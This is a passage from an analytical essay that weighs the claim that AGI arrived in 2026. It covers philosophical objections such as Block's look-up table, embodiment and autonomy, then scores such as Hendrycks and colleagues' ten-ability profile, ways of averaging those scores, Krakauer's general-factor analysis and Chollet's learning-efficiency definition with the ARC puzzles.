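Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig went further in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but programmers could give it loops and conditional instructions, so it was general-purpose in a way earlier machines were not. Later computers were much better, but they didn't need to become any more general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought language models were likewise already general and would now improve.

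The comparison with computers is helpful, but we can be so confident that computers are general because Turing proved that a general-purpose computer can imitate any other. No such theorem covers language models. A model that does a thousand kinds of task passably might still fail at the next one, so people have to test how general it is. Kenny Easwaran, writing on Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have applied his idea of universality to intelligence at all.

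Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, thought the essay had merit but found only one of the four objections it discussed to be a good one: scepticism about the metrics for AGI. (The others were attachment to a rival theory of AI, belief in human exceptionalism, and worry about the economic consequences.) The 2026 argument gives such a sceptic more to consider, because it adds expert-level results to the older evidence that systems can handle a wide range of tasks. It has not settled the matter, and *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI, still describes claims that AGI has arrived as minority views.

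### The look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could produce humanlike outputs without any genuine thinking, as *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recounts. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, used a version of this argument on Daily Nous to criticise the *Nature* article. In the thought experiment, a machine has an enormous table that lists every conversation someone could have typed so far, each with a sensible reply that a person wrote in advance. The machine finds the right row and prints the reply. It could do any task that works through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent, because the intelligence was that of the people who filled in the table.

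Chen and colleagues respond to doubts about what happens inside a model by pointing out that we don't look inside other people's heads either. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because if the table is possible even in principle, being intelligent can't just *mean* producing the right outputs, and their starting definition fails as a definition.

Their conclusion could still be true, because an inference to the best explanation requires only a good reason to prefer one explanation to its rivals. Nobody could build the table, because it would need too many entries. If the opening message can be 100 characters long and each character is one of 30, there are 30¹⁰⁰ possible openings, or about 10¹⁴⁸, while the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So when something in the real world answers well across a huge range of questions, we can be sure it isn't using a complete table.

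Maudlin says the table's size is irrelevant. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system *can* behave this way, it remains open how big such a system must be, and that language models prove it can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. The table seems unintelligent because someone worked out every answer beforehand. A language model has to answer many questions that nobody has answered before, so this reason does not apply to it, at least not completely.

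A more worrying possibility is a system that relies on stored answers or shallow patterns for *much* of what it does. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* asks sceptics to name an observable criterion that a chatbot fails. For such a system, they can do this by changing a question so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where well-chosen behavioural tests helped show how a model makes its predictions. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts what people will do in new experiments better than models that researchers designed for those tasks. But when testers removed the instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still predicted people's usual choices, which suggests that it wasn't using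 what the instructions meant.

### Knowledge of a system's origin

Maudlin's second argument is stronger. An inference should use everything we know, and we know that a person's answers come from a human brain, while a company built the chatbot to produce humanlike answers. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people make convincing fakes.

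This explains why we can credit people with general intelligence on such weak evidence. After talking to a stranger on a train for five minutes, we assume that she can also follow a map, remember the conversation tomorrow and learn a card game, because people who talk like that nearly always can. We have no such background knowledge about a new kind of machine, so we need more evidence to credit it with general intelligence. Chen and colleagues overlook this difference when they treat it as generous to AI sceptics that we have far more evidence for models than for the stranger.

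How much more depends on the rival explanation. Suppose the rival is that a model has memorised its answers. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of ability over memory = old odds × P(correct answer if able) / P(correct answer if memorised).

If the test uses published problems, an able model and one that relied on memory might both have a 0.9 chance of answering correctly. The ratio is then 1, so a correct answer doesn't help us distinguish them. If the problems are new, the able model might still have a 0.9 chance while the other had 0.1. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that the model is able by 9, and three independent ones multiply them by 729. Knowing how a model learned is therefore a good reason to discount results on old exams, but not good results on new problems.

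In *AI and the human mind*, a letter *Nature* published in reply, Vannacci (2026) argues that we don't need to infer general intelligence from behaviour when we know the mechanism that produces it. We don't fully understand how human minds work, so we can only explain people's behaviour by their intelligence. But we do know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and he thinks that is enough to explain what they do. He says that to establish AGI, we would need behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain.

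No machine whose behaviour is determined by its parts could meet this requirement, although Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. A complete theory of the brain would also be an odd reason to stop calling people intelligent. He could exempt people, because he thinks our concept of intelligence comes from them, but this would exclude machines by stipulation. "Predicts the next piece of text" describes what training rewards, not what the model learned in order to do it. Othello-GPT learned to predict moves, and researchers had to investigate it to find out that it kept track of the board. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says in Johnson's article that there is still no detailed account of how language models' abilities emerged.

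Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the appeal to best explanations for a different reason. Nobody weighs up whether the conjurors Penn and Teller are doing real magic, because we know that their methods could only simulate it. He thinks the same is true of computers, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. The analogy works for magic because magic excludes sleight of hand by definition. But Feser and his opponents disagree about whether intelligence also excludes certain methods by definition, so the analogy can't settle the question.

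Salvaggio (2026) makes a narrower objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He argues that engineers design language models to produce the signs of thought, so testing for thought by looking for those signs is circular. This is a good reason to distrust fluent, sympathetic or confident prose, but a much weaker reason to distrust a working program. Salvaggio more or less grants this when he observes that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

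Knowing a system's origin is most useful when it helps us find gaps in the system's abilities. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter writes on his blog that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He suggests the reason is that judges often have political or practical motives that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model that learns from the opinions is never exposed to them. A commenter replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, but experienced judges can still do a task that the models couldn't, and bar exam results alone would not have revealed this gap.

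### Story's charge, and whether intelligence needs a body

The article rejects the objection that general intelligence requires a body as an anthropocentric bias. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, it says that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

Daniel Story, in the comments there, thinks they changed the standard halfway through. They began by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that *humans* can do, and humans use their minds to control their movements and deal with physical things. So they can't fairly complain that a critic who points out that chatbots can't do this is using a human standard, because their own definition uses one.

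Whether a model can do "almost all" human cognitive tasks can depend on whether we count the physical ones. Suppose there are 100 human cognitive tasks, 20 of which involve moving about or handling objects, and a model can do 76 of the other 80 but none of the 20. It can do 95% of the tasks if we leave out the physical ones, which is arguably "almost all", but only 76% if we include them, which isn't.

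One possible defence is that the paper calls its definition a starting point, then refines the concept by considering cases, from Einstein to aliens to oracles. On this reading, humans show *how much* breadth is enough but don't determine which tasks count. A person is no less intelligent for being unable to control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and the same might be true of an alien that can't ride a bicycle.

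This makes the argument consistent, but someone then has to choose the tasks in another way, just as someone has to choose the weights in Dhar and colleagues' formula for generality. The cases don't provide a neutral way to choose them either. An oracle that only answers questions is very like a chatbot, so anyone who doubts that a chatbot is generally intelligent will probably doubt it about the oracle too. Feser finds a similar problem with the word "cognitive". If it means "requiring intelligence", the definition is circular, and if it means something else, the authors need to say what.

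Story is right about the argument as written, but it is easy to repair by claiming only that models can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do *through text and images on a screen*. This is a more modest claim than "human-level intelligence", but it still covers much of what people do with their minds.

The Hawking example doesn't help much in any case, because Hawking had a body and had grown up using it, as Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out. Conner suspects that the real reason for requiring embodiment is that an intelligent system must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. If so, a body isn't strictly necessary, since an agent that writes a program, runs it and corrects it after reading the error message also gets feedback.

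### Goals and autonomy

The authors accept that language models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only after a user gives them a task. They deny that this matters and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that gives accurate answers, but only when asked.

Conner thinks this is far too quick. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations. A commenter on Leiter Reports supports this claim by arguing that nobody has specified the task in a truly novel situation, so a general system has to work out for itself what is worth doing. The commenter concludes that if a person always has to do this for the system, the general intelligence belongs to the person.

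Separating final goals from instrumental ones helps here. A lawyer whose client wants to keep his house takes her final goal from him, and this doesn't make her less intelligent. But she would be a poor lawyer if he also had to tell her which documents to request. A system that carries out long tasks must choose its own instrumental goals, notice when one has become pointless, and replace it. Testers can measure this skill like any other. Another commenter on the same blog cites evidence that reasoning models set subgoals and return to them when an approach fails.

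Conner's requirement is therefore partly right. General intelligence seems to include choosing intermediate goals, but not wanting anything for its own sake. The commenter also suggests that companies choose to build models without independent goals because they want them to be predictable, and mentions research systems that generate their own goals.

Richardson and colleagues argue that no current agent frames the problem it is solving, which means deciding which problem is worth working on and revising that choice when the work goes badly. They count framing as part of intelligence because they define intelligence as a process of attempting, failing and revising. Someone who defines intelligence by results can reply that a badly framed problem will normally lead to bad results, so good enough tests should detect the failure.

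### Few examples and confident mistakes

Children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. The article replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who reached it in one.

That is true of chess. But if both players took up an unfamiliar game tomorrow, most of us would bet on the one who had learned faster, and many people would say she was more intelligent. Defenders of the definition can reply that it concerns what a system can do, not how it gained that ability. But learning a new game from a few examples is also a cognitive task that humans can do, so the definition should cover learning efficiency too. A model that lacked it would have a gap in its abilities, however many olympiad medals it had won. Existing models have some of this ability, since they can pick up a new pattern within a single conversation.

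Language models also confidently state falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. One reply is that humans have false memories and cognitive biases too, and often assert them confidently. This shows that making mistakes doesn't rule out intelligence, but a commenter on Daily Nous raises the harder problem that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are unreliable, while a model's errors are unpredictable.

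Suppose two advisers each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first says she is unsure about 25 of her answers, which include all her mistakes. The second sounds equally sure of everything. A client can act on the first adviser's other 75 answers but cannot tell which of the second's to trust.

Some evidence suggests that models are more like the second adviser. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a weakness in practical reasoning, one of the domains the article itself lists, so it counts against the claimed depth,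 though it doesn't show that the models lack breadth.

### The older meaning of AGI

That essay is the longer version of a second reply that *Nature* published. In it, Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly object that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an example. They think current systems fall short of this because the systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

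Another argument is that behaviour alone gives no insight into the processes behind it. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

These two complaints don't fit together well. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent only by the rewards it earns, so a look-up table that took the same actions would get the same score. Anyone who wants to exclude systems that look intelligent but work by the wrong mechanism therefore needs a different definition. The pigeons don't show that behaviour is uninformative, because we could discover their limits by giving them other tasks.

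The complaint about unfamiliar situations is more serious, and it doesn't depend on the one about mechanisms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which surveys models' performance on psychological tests, also reports that success is often brittle and that small changes to a test can cause a model to make mistakes. Someone who wants to infer general intelligence from behaviour should give these failures as much weight as the medals. How often they occur in the strongest models has to be measured, and the answer may change with each release.

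Chen and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to either letter.

### What the inference supports

The behavioural evidence supports the claim that language models are competent at a very wide range of tasks that people do with words, symbols and pictures, often at or above the level of a trained adult. This is enough for general intelligence in the sense of competence across many kinds of task, and it easily meets a weak threshold.

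The phrase "human-level" is less clearly useful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, which makes a single scale misleading. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post about the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a grab bag of abilities and answers the title question yes in one sense and no in another. It also objects that the article slides from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many readers associate with superintelligence or robots from films.

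The inference does not support any conclusion about a system's goals. The definition of intelligence it uses does not require autonomy, so a system could meet it while doing nothing until someone typed a question. Carlsmith's argument for AI risk depends on planning, strategic awareness and objectives that lead a system to seek power. Someone can accept that AGI in this sense arrived in February 2026 without accepting that any system has those properties.

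Researchers would need different evidence to infer goals from behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that what models say sometimes doesn't match what they do as agents, so a model's statements about its aims are a poor guide. Beliefs seem easier to infer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models, unlike early ones, are coherent enough that ascribing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well. A similar study of goals would need to follow agents through long tasks and check whether they kept pursuing the same end when the instructions, rewards and available means changed.

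## Scoring a profile of human mental abilities

If human-level intelligence is a collection of abilities, we can list them and score a machine on each. Psychologists have been drawing up such lists from people's test results for over a century. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted one of them to give AI systems an overall score from 0% to 100%, and GPT-5 got 57%. The scores for each ability are useful, but the overall score is harder to interpret, because it depends on how one combines them and because abilities that tend to occur together in people may not do so in machines.

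### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, which he called *g*, explained the pattern.

To calculate g, researchers give many people the same set of tests and look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between them. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r,

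share of variation captured = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

Five unrelated tests have an r of 0, so the share is 20%, which is one test's worth. If r is 0.4, the share rises to 52%. For people, the share is typically between 40% and 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. So g accounts for a lot, but a person's scores on different tests can still vary considerably.

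There is little doubt about the pattern. Krakauer notes that different sets of tests produce nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and that g predicts education and job performance well. People still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. His critic Godfrey Thomson argued that correlations would also appear if each test drew on many small, separate mental processes, because any two tests would then share some of them. One ability might also help another develop, as when reading builds a vocabulary that makes further reading easier. On these last two accounts, g could summarise a person's abilities accurately without causing them, as a price index does with prices.

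Later psychologists put g at the top of a hierarchy. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three of them, the level below g contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and comprehension-knowledge (what someone has learned). The bottom level contains over 80 narrow abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from Kevin McGrew's version of the theory, including smell and touch. Nearly all major IQ tests given in person by psychologists now follow the theory to some extent.

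### Ten abilities at 10% each

McGrew also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks and 31 others. The paper defines AGI as a system at least as good as a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. It leaves out the physical abilities on McGrew's list and some of the sensory ones, combines two kinds of knowledge, and splits long-term memory into storing and retrieving. Each of the resulting ten abilities is worth 10 points.

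| Ability | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in advanced school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
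| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Judge whether a video is physically plausible | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal, or copy out a passage | 3 | 3 |
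| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These figures are from the December 2025 version and are based on both published benchmarks and tasks that a person can set and mark by hand. Some are trick questions. After watching *Star Wars*, for instance, the system has to say that Ben Kenobi never mentions Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise testers to rephrase questions or write similar ones, in case a company has trained its model on the originals.

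Many of the marks are all or nothing. A system earns the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts only if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) puts GPT-5's rate above 30%. A successor that cut this to 6% would be much more reliable but would still earn none of the 4 points. The total score can therefore stay the same while a model improves, then jump when the model passes a threshold.

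A score of 100% also doesn't correspond to an ordinary graduate. For full marks on the pattern puzzles, a system must reach the 90th percentile of people, a level nine out of ten people don't reach. It must also be able to generate a short video, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which a person can't do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" across everything tested. Their results table doesn't include an actual person's score, so it doesn't show whether a typical well-educated adult would get 95% or 75%. If such an adult would get 75%, a system scoring 57% is much closer to human level than its score suggests.

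The official page of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so no 2026 model had an official score. Anyone can score a newer model, since the tasks are public and mostly simple, but two scorers could reasonably disagree. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest it might earn the one point out of 100 for adapting to unstated rules, which GPT-5 missed, but this is a guess. The 57% figure is GPT-5's score from 2025 and doesn't apply to any other model.

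### The zero for storing memories

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage because its training ended before its release, so the model itself keeps nothing between conversations. The tests require a new session with external tools such as internet search switched off. In one task, the system reads a 3,000-word story and must answer questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, it learns a named cipher and must later encrypt a message with it.

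Developers can work around this gap by putting a huge amount of text in front of the model at once, or by letting it search a database of saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because they use one strength to hide the lack of another. They argue that long inputs take a lot of computing power and won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, and that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning.

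Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view of tools. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. I think he is right about what a system can accomplish, but his point fits a memory test poorly. Someone with severe amnesia may manage fairly well with a good notebook, but we would still say their memory was poor. Similarly, if a model can take notes during the test, recalling a phone number only shows that the harness can save a file.

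It makes most sense to report results both for the model alone and for the model with its harness. The first result describes the model's own abilities, and the second is more relevant to what people can do with the product or what it might do to them.

Khoja, who is also one of the 33 authors, and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps. They think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. These forecasts are largely about memory, because a model with no memory storage can't score more than 90%.

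### Combining the marks

A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth averages 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting lets a system collect points for things like speed even if it can't retain anything between sessions, and he doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

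Another response is to change the average. The arithmetic mean adds the ten marks and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals, is harsher still on low marks. With the first nine abilities at 100%, the three means are:

| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
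|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 91% | 79.4% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show the problem with the geometric mean. A system that goes from remembering nothing to remembering 1% of what it should has barely changed, yet its score rises from 0% to 63%. The arithmetic mean has the opposite problem, since it gives nearly the same score to a system with no memory as to one with a poor memory.

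Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between them. All three means belong to one family,

M(p) = (average of the marks, each raised to the power p)^(1/p),

where p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and p = −1 the harmonic, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati calculates M for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. A system with even marks keeps the same score throughout, while an uneven one drops as p falls. GPT-4 ends up with 7% and GPT-5 with 24%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, the total in an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

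He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but one of its scores is zero, so the true geometric mean is 0%. He gets 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The result matches a floor of one millionth of full marks, and a floor a million times smaller would give about 4%. The 24% figure is more robust, since using true zeros would lower it only to about 22%.

Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of puzzles. This argument seems weak to me. The percentage on a puzzle set depends on how hard its makers made the puzzles, so there is no reason to expect it to match a measure of general intelligence.

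The case for penalising uneven profiles is that abilities depend on each other. Even excellent reasoning can't make up for forgetting a long project every evening. But some abilities aren't essential in this way. A deaf adult would score zero for auditory processing, so a geometric mean would absurdly put her general intelligence at zero. Memory is a harder case. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting new memories of events. He kept an above-average IQ but needed care for the rest of his life. Whether he was still generally intelligent depends on whether the term refers to how well he could think or what he could manage, and choosing an averaging formula doesn't settle that question.

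The weights can also be disputed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes its categories from the same Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but gives half the total to sensorimotor ability, on the view that the body is central to human thinking. A chatbot that did everything else perfectly would score 50% on that measure, but it would lose no points for lacking a body on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure.

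### Google DeepMind's levels and its later list

Google DeepMind has tried two other ways of measuring progress towards AGI. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, sorts systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. "Emerging" means at least as good as an unskilled person, "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, and "Expert" and "Virtuoso" mean the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Compilers and calculators are placed at level 0, "No AI", by definition, however well they perform.

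Comparing a system with skilled adults gives a meaningful standard for tasks such as reading brain scans, which an average person can't do at all. In 2023 Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and said nobody had yet built a Competent AGI. They also rated the best language models as Competent on a few narrow tasks, such as writing short essays. These ratings are now out of date, and the grid alone isn't enough to update them, because it doesn't specify which tasks a general system has to do.

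*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a framework that partly fills that gap. Endigest, a site that publishes automatic summaries of company blogs, lists the framework's ten abilities as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of people, then locate each system within the range of human results. This would supply the human comparison that the 57% lacks. But DeepMind launched the framework together with a competition to build the tests, so it was still mostly a plan.

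The choice between the two lists of ten affects the verdict. DeepMind's list has no separate place for general knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics, the three areas where GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points. If we simply removed those areas, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 40% (28 of 70 points), and GPT-4's from 27% to 13%. Both lists draw on respectable psychology, and I don't see how we could choose between them on psychological grounds alone.

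### Whether machines have a general factor

If models' abilities were correlated as people's are, it would matter less which abilities are on the list, because good scores on some would predict good scores on the rest. Krakauer tested this by treating models like people taking an IQ test. He collected results for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing.

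The general factor at first appears very large. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlapping results, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive. For the 19 models with scores on five core benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variation, far more than it does in people.

Much of this could be an effect of time. If we tested children aged 5 to 15, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary, because older children have more of both. Newer models are likewise better than older ones at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the formula for the share captured gives

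(1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 ≈ 0.77.

A general factor of 77% is still larger than the human one. Krakauer also cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66% across 591 models.

The "fall" in his title is a drop from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes it to companies' models becoming more specialised, for example in coding or in long chains of reasoning. This is plausible, but there were only seven models in each period. The rise in the average score from 59% to 80% between the two periods could also explain the drop. When many models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences between them are small and partly due to luck, which lowers correlations even if no models have become more specialised.

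Krakauer also claims that beneath the general factor, models trade one skill off against another. After he removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. This average doesn't show a trade-off, because the arithmetic produces almost the same number anyway. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the factor, so removing it leaves roughly how far a model's result on each test lies above or below its own average. Those five differences must add up to about zero, so if some are positive others have to be negative, and the expected average correlation is −1/4. The way some benchmarks still group together (hard mathematics with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic with coding) may be meaningful.

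His evidence for a second general factor is also weak. It comes from four models released after September 2024, too few for a significance test, and the larger samples he could test didn't confirm the factor.

### What the factor can and can't tell us

So there probably is a general factor across language models, at least on the benchmarks Krakauer used. Its cause could be quite different from the cause of g in people. Most of the models share a basic design and learned from overlapping collections of text, and companies work to improve their results on the same well-known tests. Ilić and Gignac, as Krakauer reports, call what they found achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembles acquired knowledge and they saw little sign of fluid reasoning. (François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, makes the related objection that skill is not intelligence.)

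A more basic limitation is that factor analysis detects only abilities on which the test-takers differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage. If every model did, scores on that test could not correlate with scores on any other, and adding it would not weaken the general factor. Factor analysis could therefore find a very strong general factor among models that are all unable to store new memories.

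Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list from differences between people, so it can miss abilities that practically everyone has. IQ tests, for example, don't check whether someone knows that a dropped glass falls. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right to add tasks that most people find trivial, such as judging whether a video is physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did only slightly better than chance on a benchmark of this kind in 2025.

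A test score can also mean something different in a machine than in a person. According to Khoja and Hiscott, top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they read a description of each puzzle than when they see the picture. A low score on the pictures would normally suggest poor reasoning in a person with good eyesight, but in a model it may mostly reflect poor vision. Hendrycks and colleagues give half the marks for these puzzles to each version, which at least makes the difference visible.

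They also caution that fluid reasoning, which strongly predicts people's other abilities, need not do so in AI. They chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. Their score therefore doesn't depend on machines having anything like g. In Dhar and colleagues' terms, it doesn't need "realism", the belief that a single inner quality produces the results, but it does need "stability", the assumption that a fixed set of tasks will remain representative. Their example of how this assumption can fail is an engineer who designs a robot for handball and badminton and finds that it can't play polo.

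For that reason the profile is much better evidence about the abilities it includes than about others. We can infer from GPT-5's marks that in 2025 it was good at mathematics and had no lasting memory of its own. A person's IQ might also let us infer how they would do at an ability that wasn't tested, but GPT-5's overall score of 57% doesn't.

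## Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently

No list of abilities can include every task, so another approach is to test how well a system learns tasks that are new to it. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, based a definition of intelligence on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce as much skill as they want by writing the solution into the program or training it on a huge number of examples.

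A person who plays chess well must have learned it and can probably learn other things too, but a chess program's skill doesn't support the same inference. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the people who created it. He concludes that intelligence should mean how efficiently a system turns its experience and prior knowledge into new skill.

In Chen and colleagues' example, the player who mastered chess in one year is more intelligent by this definition than the one who took ten, if both started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard each year.

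### The formula and two learners

In simplified form, Chollet's definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

- Value is how much we care about the task. Chollet accepts that this is subjective, so someone has to choose it, as with the weights in Dhar and colleagues' formula.
- Skill is how well the system performs once its training is over.
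- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, measured against the length of the solution. If a slow learner needs the same information five times, it counts five times, so experience can exceed 1.
- Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how much of the solution is still missing from the system's prior knowledge and the simplest rule that fits its training.

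Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The simplest rule is that every number above zero is a "yes". The learner is then tested on −0.1, which is also a "yes", so the simplest rule fails. A learner that remembered both points and copied the answer of the nearer one would be right. A task is difficult in this sense if the simplest rule that fits the earlier examples works poorly on new ones.

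Suppose two learners take up an unfamiliar board game and both reach the point of winning 80% of their games. For both learners, we set the task's value at 1, its generalisation difficulty at 0.5 and the learner's priors at 0.2. The quick learner needs 0.8 units of experience and the slow one needs 3.8.

Quick learner: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4

Slow learner: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.1

The two players are equally skilled, but the quick learner is four times as intelligent by this measure. A third player with the winning strategy programmed in would also win 80% of its games, but its generalisation difficulty would be 0 because it would have nothing left to work out, so its intelligence at this game would also be 0.

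The full formula also averages over the courses of training that a system might receive. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest possible programs. He wanted a definition that would give AI researchers a useful target, and he does not claim that it is the one true definition.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay in dialogue form, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. That seems right. We would still call an old judge intelligent if her rulings were excellent but she was very bad at learning new card games.

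The definition also fits some arguments about AI risk better than others. A system that needed enormous amounts of training to learn hacking can break into a computer just as well as one that learned quickly, and Carlsmith's argument requires only that it has the skill. Learning efficiency matters more when the system faces a defence that its training didn't cover.

### The grid puzzles

Chollet released the first ARC-AGI puzzles with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to colour the largest shape red and leave the others unchanged. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

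The puzzles are meant to keep both terms in the formula's denominator, experience and prior knowledge, small. They provide only a handful of examples to limit experience. To limit prior knowledge, they avoid words, arrows and anything else that people have to learn. They rely instead on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to have from birth.

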